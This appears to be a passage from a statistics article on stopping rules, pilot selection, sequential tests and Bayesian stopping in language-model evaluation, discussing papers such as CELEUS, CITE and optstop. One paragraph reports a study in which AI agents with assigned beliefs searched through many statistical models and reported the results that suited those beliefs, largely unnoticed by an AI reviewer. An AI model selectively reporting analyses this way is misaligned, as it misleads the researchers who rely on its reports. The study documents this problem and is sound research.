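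The simplest remedy is to give every prompt the same number of extra completions. If the budget doesn't allow this, the researcher can choose the prompts for extra sampling at random. Extra completions for prompts chosen because of their results are still useful for studying those prompts, but the overall average should then come from the first batch alone.

### Stopping at the first hit

A researcher looking for a rare behaviour may sample until it appears once, on the Nth completion, and report a rate of 1/N. This estimate is far too high on average. For a true rate p, its expected value is

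E[1/N] = −p ln(p)/(1 − p)

At a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.65%. Early hits cause most of the error. The first hit appears within ten completions 10% of the time. The estimate is then between 10% and 100%, and these cases contribute 2.9 percentage points to the average. The relative error is larger for rarer behaviours. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate.

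Sampling until the behaviour has appeared r times, with r fixed in advance at 2 or more, allows an unbiased estimate:

p̂ = (r − 1)/(N − 1)

Sampling stops on a hit, so the estimator leaves out the last completion and uses the N − 1 before it. The probability of stopping at N is C(N − 1, r − 1) pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ. Multiplying by (r − 1)/(N − 1) turns C(N − 1, r − 1) into C(N − 2, r − 2), and the result is p times the probability that the (r − 1)th hit comes on completion N − 1. These probabilities add up to 1 over all N, so the estimator's expected value is p, which means it is unbiased.

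With ten hits, the naive estimate r/N is about 11% too high on average. The unbiased estimate has a standard error of about 35% of the rate.

Sampling until a fixed number of hits, even just one, can still give a valid interval. If the r-th hit comes on completion N, the lower limit is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson lower limit for r hits in N completions, and the upper limit is the ordinary upper limit for r − 1 hits in N − 1. If the first hit comes on the 50th completion, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 7.3%. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 hit in 50 runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so it remains valid under this stopping rule but is wider than necessary.

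### A declared rule with a minimum and a maximum

Schaeffer and colleagues used a more careful version of this rule to measure pass@k on mathematics problems. For each problem and model checkpoint, they set a minimum of 2¹⁴ (16,384) samples, then continued until they had 10 successes or 2¹⁵ (32,768) samples. The pass@k estimator needs at least k samples, and the minimum exceeds their largest k of 10,000. Sampling beyond the minimum helps with the hardest problems, which might otherwise have no successes.

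The rule's dependence on results does not affect most problems. If a problem has at least ten successes by the minimum of 16,384 samples, sampling stops there. If successes are very rare, sampling nearly always continues to the maximum of 32,768. Bias arises only between these cases and is largest at a success rate of about 1 in 2,600, where the observed rate is about 8% too high on average. At rates above 1 in 1,000 or below 1 in 10,000, the bias is at most 0.2% of the rate.

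Even the 8% bias is small compared with the random error, which is about 30% of the rate when there are ten successes. The bias would be removed entirely by using 9/(N − 1) as the estimate for problems where sampling stopped at the tenth success, and the ordinary share of successes for all others.

This calculation is possible only because Schaeffer and colleagues published the rule, but their totals don't quite match it. They report about 500 million samples for 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using at most nine model sizes with eight checkpoints each. That is at least 54,000 samples per problem and checkpoint, well above the stated maximum. The extra samples would do no harm if they were added without regard to the results, but the published rule doesn't cover them.

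### Choosing prompts on pilot data

A prompt with an extreme pilot score usually scores closer to the average when the researcher tests it again, an effect called regression to the mean. Some prompts score high because their true success rate is high and others because of luck, which doesn't carry over to new completions. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, prompts that a model solves in both of two pilot completions have an average true rate of 75%, and prompts that it solves in ten out of ten have an average of 92%.

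Bogdan and colleagues ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten problems with success rates between 25% and 75%, or three to seven correct answers. A problem with a true rate of 50% passes this test 89% of the time. One with a true rate of 90% passes only 7% of the time, but many of the problems may be this easy for a capable model. Suppose the 1,000 problems include 800 with a true rate of 95%, 150 with 90% and 50 with 50%. About 64 would pass, and about 20 of those would have true rates of 90% or more.

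This doesn't bias the importance scores, because those come from new continuations. It would bias any figure that reused the ten trials, such as the average success rate of the chosen problems. The selection also limits the conclusions to problems that the model seems to solve only some of the time. Running each chosen problem 50 more times would have removed most of the ones that passed by luck.

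Macar and colleagues used larger pilots. For their résumé experiment, they ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight prompts whose answers varied. With 100 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, compared with 16 points for ten runs, so prompts would rarely be kept by luck.

In one experiment on hints, researchers ran each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 points. If a hint had no effect and the answer's rate was 20%, a question would still pass about 4% of the time. Real effects would also look too large. If a hint raised the rate from 20% to 30% on every question, about half of the questions would pass, and their average increase would be 15 points in the runs used to select them but only 10 in new runs.

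In the next step, Macar and colleagues did sample new answers after copying longer and longer parts of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint. But they had also chosen each trace because it ended in the hinted answer, and new samples can't correct for that. Any trace that ends in a particular answer must raise the rate of that answer from its starting level to nearly 100%, whether or not there was a hint. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence that the hint biased the reasoning. A better test would compare these traces with traces that reached the same answer without a hint.

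When a researcher selects cases using noisy measurements, new samples remove the bias if the researcher measures the same quantity again and reports every selected case. New samples don't make the selected cases representative, and selecting again based on them brings the bias back. If collecting new samples is too expensive, the researcher can check whether the selection matters by comparing the selected cases with randomly chosen ones. For example, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces at the five positions with the highest measured importance, and reported similar results at randomly chosen positions.

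### Stopping at a target width

Stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough is largely harmless for rates near 50%, because the width there depends almost entirely on the number of completions, not on whether the result is the one the researcher hoped for. In a comparison of two such rates, the false-positive rate stays close to 5%. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that the coverage of intervals produced by this stopping rule approaches its nominal level as the target width shrinks.

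The method fails when the early answers all agree. Suppose the true rate is 90%, and the researcher samples ten completions, then continues until the normal interval is no wider than ±10 points. All ten completions are hits 35% of the time. Sampling then stops, because the normal interval has zero width, but that interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval thus covers the true rate at most 65% of the time. The estimate is also biased upward, averaging 92.5% if the researcher takes 35 completions in total whenever the first ten disagree.

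The Wilson interval largely avoids this problem. Ten hits out of ten give an interval from 72% to 100%, which is too wide to stop sampling. If every answer is a hit, sampling stops after 16 completions, with an interval from 81% to 100% that contains the true rate. Graded scores have a similar problem, because the first few scores may happen to be close together and make the standard deviation look too small. A fixed minimum sample size reduces the risk. Using early data only to choose the final sample size is safer still.

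### Unstable circuits and chance findings

Choosing which data to analyse, and how, can have the same effect as choosing when to stop. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for circuits, small sets of connections inside a model that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, they usually score each connection by how much altering it changes the output, average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones.

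Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. For individual prompts, a connection's score varied by about half its average, even when they calculated the effect exactly. With a common approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

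The figure of 0.56 may overstate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling old ones, the average index was 0.79. New datasets also differ by chance, so at the same size they should not produce more stable circuits than resampled ones. The index may be lower under resampling because drawing with replacement duplicates some prompts and leaves out others, which reduces the variety in each dataset.

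Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one case the index fell to 0.07, with only one connection shared between a circuit of nine connections and a circuit of six. In circuits this small, a few connections near the cut-off can change the index a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

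*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much such settings affect the conclusions. It ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, working out which person in a sentence receives something. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and the layers where it mainly lies. Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, and 73.2% of pairs of these claims disagreed. The most common claim placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

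Part of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The surviving combinations were also unbalanced, with one of the four evaluation metrics accounting for 52% of them. The study covered only one model and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

In Mahale's comparison, using the same sample of prompts throughout reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while using the same metric reduced it to 59.4%. A researcher who resamples the prompts but uses only one metric could therefore miss most of the disagreement. This is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who compared individual connections and kept the other settings constant. Mahale compared broad claims while everything else varied, so differences between samples of prompts had little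 influence.

Some findings are entirely due to chance. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain areas because they had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error with a language model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The analysis correlates many components of the model's activations with whether a film review is positive, and some correlations are significant at the 5% level.

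Correcting for the number of tests removes this error. For harder cases, the paper recommends also running the whole analysis on randomised versions of the model. Twenty such versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, because if the real model gives the strongest result of the 21, the p-value is 1/21. The paper also distinguishes sampling error, which more samples reduce, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit a model equally well. More samples can't decide between those explanations.

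Automated analysis makes it cheap to try many options. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about the answer to a research question, then had the agents analyse social and medical datasets. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. On a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

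The agents' choices of which models to try and which result to report both widened the gap. Another AI system judged 86% of the reports to be free of major errors, so readers would rarely have noticed the selection. These agents analysed survey and health data, but an agent that searches through prompts, metrics and sentences in a reasoning trace has just as much freedom to choose.

### Planning from earlier data

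Researchers can legitimately use data to plan a sample size if those data are separate from the data that will answer the question. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how monetary gains and losses would feel and to choose between gambles. They treated each series of requests with its own random seed as one simulated participant. They used an earlier dataset with 60 participants per model to check whether 30 would be enough for the main study.

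They drew between 5 and 60 participants with replacement from the earlier data, recalculated the results and repeated this 100 times for each sample size. The spread of the 100 results estimates the standard error at that size. They did the same for the number of questions per participant. As expected, halving the number of participants made the standard errors about √2 times larger.

For the typical parameter, returning to the full design would reduce the standard error by only 0.5% of the parameter's value. Shrinking a standard error by a factor of √2 reduces it by 29%, so the standard error with 30 participants must be about 1.7% of the value, which is small. In the worst case, the reduction was 15.9% of the value, which implies a standard error of about half the value. This occurred for parameters of the choice model when it described a language model's choices poorly. The smaller design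 is therefore adequate for most of the results but not all.

The method assumes that answers vary as much in the new study as in the old one, but Marks and Vollberg changed the prompts between the two. The old prompts lacked some spaces between sentences and didn't state that the chance of winning was 50%. Clearer prompts could make answers more or less variable. They acknowledge not testing the assumption directly. Repeating the resampling on the new data would test it, and piloting the new prompts on a few participants would have given a warning in time to change the design.

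The resampling also covers only variation between seeds, and not the effect of the prompt's wording, which was the same for all participants.

### What a preregistration has to fix

A preregistration is a dated, public plan that researchers write before they collect the data. For a study that samples from a language model, it should state:

- the quantity to estimate, and how the researcher will choose the prompts, traces or positions
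- the model version, temperature and other sampling settings
- the number of prompts and of completions per prompt, or the full stopping rule with its minimum and maximum
- when the researcher may add completions, and for which prompts
- the grader, its instructions, and how to score refusals, cut-off answers and failed requests
- the main comparison, its test or interval, and the smallest difference that matters

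The scoring rules can matter as much as the sample size. Marks and Vollberg's program took the last number in each answer as the rating. An audit showed that one model sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation. In Messing's study, the share of variance due to prompt wording depended on how cut-off answers were treated. If researchers choose scoring rules after seeing the results, readers can't tell whether the results influenced the choice.

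Mahale's study is a detailed example. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the thresholds for each conclusion and the rules for excluding data, and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A separate file records every later change, with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. When one of the seven search methods crashed in all 220 of its runs, the exclusion rule was already in place.

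A preregistered plan can still be a poor one. Mahale knew from a small trial that the rule for accepting circuits would discard far more of them under some metrics than others. Mahale disclosed this but kept the rule, so one metric dominates the results. A plan can also leave too many choices open. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between agents with opposite beliefs even after fixing the exact quantity to estimate in advance, because the agents could still choose the data, the control variables and the statistical model.

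Exploratory work doesn't need preregistration, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts such work from its recommendations. Researchers can search a trace however they like, then write down a single prediction to test on new samples. That test needs new continuations only from just before and just after one sentence, rather than from every sentence in the trace.

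## Stopping rules that allow for repeated looks

Researchers can check results during sampling and act on them without inflating the false-positive rate if their stopping rule accounts for the checks in advance. Testing five times as data accumulate, at the usual 5% level, finds a difference where none exists about 14% of the time, so each test has to be stricter. Interim looks suit a study with a few scheduled checks, and Wald's sequential test suits a choice between two stated rates. Confidence sequences allow a check after every completion.

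### Planned interim looks

Designs for planned looks at the data come from clinical trials. The researcher fixes the maximum sample size and the number of looks, then sets the thresholds so that the chance of crossing at least one of them is 5% if there is no true difference.

Pocock's design (1977) uses the same threshold at every look. With five equally spaced looks, the z-score has to exceed 2.41 instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming design (1979) starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at each look. For five looks, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, so the last is only slightly stricter than 1.96.

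Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% power takes 388 completions per condition if the researcher tests once. With five looks, the maximum rises to about 477 under Pocock's design and about 400 under O'Brien–Fleming. If the 10-point difference is real, both designs often stop early and on average use roughly a fifth fewer completions than the single test. If there is no difference, they nearly always run to their maximum.

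Lan and DeMets (1983) removed the need to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. The researcher instead declares how much of the 5% false positive rate can be used up to each point in the study. If this amount grows in proportion to the sample, a first look after 20% of the completions can use 1%, which gives a threshold of 2.58. The next threshold depends on when the next look happens, and that timing still can't depend on the results.

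These designs control false positives but don't correct the estimated difference for early stopping. If the O'Brien–Fleming design stops at its second look, after about 160 completions per condition, the observed difference must be at least 18 points, even if the true difference is 10. Software for clinical trials can calculate adjusted estimates and intervals.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945 for quality control, chooses between two stated rates without a fixed sample size. An evaluator could use it to decide whether a model fails on 1% or 5% of completions, accepting a 5% risk of error in either direction.

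1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.05/0.01 = 5. After each clean completion, multiply it by 0.95/0.99 = 0.96.
3. Accept 5% if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19. Accept 1% if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise sample another completion.

Two immediate failures bring the ratio to 25, so the test accepts 5%. Without any failures, the ratio falls below 1/19 at the 72nd completion, because ln(19)/0.0412 = 71.4, where 0.0412 is the drop in the logarithm of the ratio per clean completion. A failure cancels out about 39 clean completions, which gives this schedule:

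| Failures so far | Accept 5% if the latest failure came by completion | Accept 1% at completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

A fixed design with the same error rates needs about 170 completions by the normal approximation and 181 by an exact binomial calculation, which concludes that the rate is 5% if there are at least five failures. Wald's test takes 112 completions on average if the true rate is 1% and 79 if it is 5%. When the true rate is 1%, the test wrongly concludes that it is 5% in 2.9% of runs. This is below the permitted 5% because the failure that ends the test usually raises the ratio well above 19. When the true rate is 5%, the test wrongly concludes that it is 1% in almost exactly 5% of runs.

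The saving nearly disappears if the true rate lies between the two. At 2.5%, the test takes about 157 completions on average, and a single run can take far more. An evaluator can cap the number of completions, but the cap changes the error rates and has to be part of the plan.

The result is a choice between two rates, not an estimate of the rate. After 72 clean completions, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.1%, so the data are evidence against a rate of 5% but don't show that the rate is as low as 1%.

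### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every completion, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, contrast confidence sequences with ordinary intervals, whose coverage holds only at a sample size chosen in advance.

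The usual construction runs imaginary bets against every possible rate v:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each completion, choose a stake λ from the earlier results. It is positive if the true rate seems higher than v and negative if it seems lower, and never so large that the capital could fall below zero.
3. Multiply the capital by 1 + λ(X − v), where X is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise.
4. Drop v from the interval if its capital ever reaches 20.

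If v is the true rate, X − v averages zero, so the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. Ville proved in 1939 that the capital then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues. The procedure therefore drops the true rate at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call a non-negative process an e-process if it starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the researcher stops. The capital and Wald's likelihood ratio are both examples. A stake of 4.04 against a rate of 1% multiplies the capital by 5 after a failure and by 0.96 after a clean completion.

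One simple strategy divides the initial capital evenly among all possible true rates and bets each share as if its rate were correct. After x hits in n completions, the capital against v is

1/[(n + 1) × C(n, x) vˣ(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

So the interval excludes v once the binomial probability of exactly x hits falls to 1/(20(n + 1)). The table compares this interval with one for a fixed sample size when half the completions are hits.

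| Completions | Fixed-size interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | ±15.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.9 points |

An interval that allows unlimited looks is wider than a fixed-size interval at the same n. Here it takes about 300 completions to match the fixed-size interval for 100. Better betting strategies reduce the extra width but can't eliminate it. If a researcher needs just five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming design adds only 3% to the maximum sample.

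### Stopping early on a large pool of questions

*CELEUS* (2026) uses such bets to estimate a model's error rate when correct answers or human judgments are expensive. A smaller model first predicts how the target model will score on every question in a large pool. The method then repeatedly picks a question, obtains its real score and estimates the error rate of the whole pool, using predicted scores for the questions it hasn't checked. It corrects each estimate by the gap between the latest question's real and predicted scores, divided by the probability of picking that question and by the size of the pool. Dividing by the probability keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because a question that is twice as likely to be picked counts half as much when it is. The bets use the resulting series of estimates.

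If the pool is a random sample from the wider population, there is at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the population's error rate. Half of the permitted 5% chance of failure covers the difference between the pool and the population. Allowing for that difference alone makes an interval 5 percentage points wide impossible with fewer than about 3,500 questions, so the method can't reach this precision on most small benchmarks.

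In the experiments, labelling stopped when the interval was 5 points wide. The table shows the median number of labelled questions over six pairs of models and 50 runs.

| Dataset | Questions in pool | Standard betting method | *CELEUS* without predictions or guided choice | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
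| AG News (topics of news stories) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard one, but most of the saving remained without the smaller model's predictions. Both methods allow unlimited looks. An evaluator who can commit to a sample size needs fewer than half as many labels, because a fixed random sample of 1,537 questions gives a normal interval no wider than 5 points at any accuracy. The full method doesn't save completions, because it computes the target model's outputs for the whole pool.

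The guarantee does matter for an evaluator who stops once the interval is narrow enough. *CELEUS* also tests Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the questions as results arrive. In a simulation designed to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the betting methods.

Hsu and Shekhar instead predict scores from earlier models' results on the same questions, and choose the question they expect to add most to the capital when betting against the two ends of the current interval. Coverage again doesn't depend on accurate predictions, but the method's speed does. When they bet with likelihood ratios, wrong predictions directly slow the capital's growth. When they bet on a corrected average like the one in *CELEUS*, predictions matter less, but a question with a tiny chance of selection could produce a huge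 correction, so every stake must be small.

They tested several selection rules on synthetic data, mostly in settings where the new model differed from the earlier ones to varying degrees. No rule was best in every setting, and choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive. The results in *CELEUS* are consistent with this. Its method gave every remaining question at least 40% of the chance it would have had under uniform selection, and the guided choice reduced the variance of the estimates by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and only 5% on AG News. Uniform selection is therefore a reasonable starting point, especially for a model unlike the earlier ones.

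### Certifying the most common answer

Some systems sample many answers to a question and use the most common one. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for when to stop sampling. The test certifies that an answer named in advance is the model's single most probable answer. Its false-certification rate is at most 5% under any stopping rule, and the user doesn't need a list of possible answers.

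The test is a bet on the named answer against its closest rival. With a stake of 0.5, each vote for the named answer multiplies the capital by 1.5 and each vote for the rival multiplies it by 0.5. A count of 20 to 10 gives a capital of 3.2, and 30 to 10 gives 187. The threshold is 60 instead of 20 because the test divides the allowed 5% error rate among three possible errors. The actual method averages over several stakes.

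The other two errors concern rival answers that haven't appeared yet. The test calculates an upper limit for the probability of any unseen answer, which is about 14% after 40 samples, and a lower limit for the probability of the named answer. It certifies the named answer only if that answer's lower limit is above the upper limit for unseen answers.

Ota and colleagues ran the test with two open models on AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), FrontierScience-Olympiad (science problems) and ER-REASON (emergency-room decisions). With Qwen3-30B on ER-REASON, the test certified at least 98% of cases after an average of about 12 samples. A fixed-size test that corrected for many possible answers certified only 11%, even with 256 samples or more. When the researchers deliberately named the runner-up, the highest rate of false certification in any setting was 5.2%, which is within chance variation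 of the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the user names the answer before sampling, so they can't pick whichever answer is ahead. They could instead choose the answer from a few initial samples and test it on new ones. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Stopping at a target width with optstop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's optstop package, which takes a Bayesian approach. The package fits a statistical model to the results during an evaluation and stops when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the value being estimated with 97% posterior probability, is narrower than a target such as 5 points. It applies this rule to single questions and to whole groups, such as one model on one task. It also stops if the interval is still too wide but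 has almost stopped shrinking.

A run of failures can narrow the interval before a rare success appears. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target.

Pilditch tested the package in nine conditions, which paired three types of score (right-or-wrong, 0–10 and continuous) with three levels of performance (low, middling and high). In each condition, the software ran all 2,000 trials, ten completions for each of about 200 questions, and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores would have differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

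These differences are measured against the full runs, not known true values. Each shorter run is part of a full run, so the two tend to agree, and they share any error from the choice of questions. If success rates are evenly spread, a full run of this size estimates the population mean with a standard error of 2.2 points, nearly four times the average difference.

Much of the saving also comes from the original plan being larger than it needed to be. When Pilditch cut the same data off at the same sample sizes without an adaptive rule, the averages were within 0.017 of the full run for right-or-wrong scores and within 0.003 for continuous ones. The benefit of optstop is that it finds a sufficient sample size, so the evaluator doesn't have to know it in advance.

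None of the nine cells triggered the fivefold caution, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. In a separate test on artificial data with a known success rate of 0.65%, sampling without the caution stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With the caution, sampling continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. However, this test applied the caution to estimates below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so the default might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%.

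Stopping partway through also requires the questions to be in random order. Otherwise an evaluation that begins with easy questions may stop before it reaches the hard ones. The evaluation software that runs optstop can shuffle the questions, but doesn't by default.

### Updating the allocation during a run

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses early results to decide which prompt to sample next. Its method estimates how many prompts have a success rate above a threshold, such as 90%, whereas Neyman allocation spreads completions to estimate an average precisely. Each prompt has its own Beta posterior, and the next completion goes to the prompt expected to most reduce the variance of the count of prompts above the threshold.

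For example, suppose each prompt has a uniform prior, and one prompt has succeeded in five of five completions and another in three of five. The probability that the success rate exceeds 90% is 47% for the first prompt and 1.6% for the second. One more completion should reduce the variance of the count of prompts above 90% by 0.017 if it goes to the first prompt, but by only 0.0001 if it goes to the second. Neyman allocation based on the observed variances would instead stop sampling the first prompt.

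The main version of the method predicts the next result from each prompt's average posterior success rate. Compared with sampling all prompts equally, it needed 43% to 44% fewer completions on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and GAIA (questions that require web searches). On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers, it needed more than 50% fewer. The reduction was small on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because most refusal rates were close to or above the 95% threshold and took many completions to classify. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the reduction was 54% to 84%.

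As with optstop, the main reference was the estimate from all the collected completions rather than a known true value. The savings apply to estimating how many questions have a success rate above a threshold, not to estimating the average success rate, and the two can differ greatly. On GAIA, a single run solved 17 of 27 questions, but the most probable number with a success rate above 90% was six.

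### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Kher and colleagues state that the posterior remains valid although earlier results determine which prompt comes next. Pilditch makes the same argument for stopping early. It rests on three premises:

1. The probability of the observed results depends on the true rate in the same way whatever the stopping rule. For x hits in n completions, it is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, because the decision to stop depends only on results already seen.
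2. The prior doesn't depend on the data.
3. The posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the observed results.

The stopping rule therefore doesn't affect the posterior. If the first hit comes on the 50th completion, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval from 0.5% to 10.4%, whether the researcher planned to sample 50 completions or to stop at the first hit.

Critics can accept this and still object that the interval may contain the true rate less often than stated. Suppose the true rate is exactly 50%, and a researcher keeps sampling until the 95% credible interval excludes 50%. This is certain to happen eventually, so the final interval in every such study excludes the true rate, even though the posterior is correct given the prior.

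Bayesians reply that coverage at one particular rate is the wrong standard. If true rates vary as the prior assumes, 95% of the intervals contain the true rate on average, even with early stopping. A uniform prior assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly 50%, so that case doesn't affect the average. This defence depends on the prior being reasonable, and it is weak when the true difference could plausibly be zero, as is often the case when researchers compare two prompts or two versions of a model.

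A researcher who takes that possibility seriously can give it a probability of its own and calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the alternatives predict the data. With 60 hits in 100 completions, the credible interval from a uniform prior runs from 50.2% to 69.1% and just excludes 50%, but the Bayes factor against 50% is 0.91, which slightly favours 50%. This Bayes factor is the betting capital from the earlier formula, so if the rate is 50%, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Bayesians and their critics can therefore use the same calculation for a test, although they disagree about credible intervals.

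For single questions, optstop doesn't satisfy the premise about the prior. Its Beta prior has the parameters

α = max(γp̂, 0.5) and β = max(γ(1 − p̂), 0.5), with γ = 2e^(−n/10)

where p̂ is the observed success rate after n completions. The data therefore enter both the prior and the likelihood, and the argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant no longer applies. Pilditch acknowledges this, and replies that the influence of the data-dependent part fades before an interval becomes narrow enough to stop.

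The formula supports that reply for the width rule. From the 14th completion onwards, both parameters are 0.5 whatever the results, and a question that the model always answers correctly needs nearly 60 completions before its 97% interval is narrower than 5 points. The reply is weaker for other stopping criteria or looser targets because these can end sampling sooner. The extra caution for rates below 1% also slows the fading.

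The problem doesn't carry over to the score for a whole group of questions, because optstop computes that score using a separate model with fixed priors and uses the question-level calculation only to help decide when to stop. The argument for the group's posterior holds for any stopping rule that is a function of the observed results, even one that uses a flawed posterior. The flaw matters if an evaluator reports the question-level interval as an ordinary Bayesian one.

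Coverage can also fail for reasons unrelated to stopping. In a simulation without early stopping, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals for a group covered the true population mean only about 80% of the time. The group score averages over the questions tested, so its interval includes completion variance but not the variance from choosing those questions. The two contributed equally here, so the interval was too narrow by a factor of √2, which implies 82% coverage. The interval seems suitable for claims about the tested questions, but not about the population they were drawn from.

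The tests of optstop that use early stopping and known success rates report the accuracy of the estimates but not the coverage of the intervals. An evaluator can check coverage without calling a language model by simulating results at several known rates, applying the planned stopping rule, and counting how often the final interval contains the true rate.
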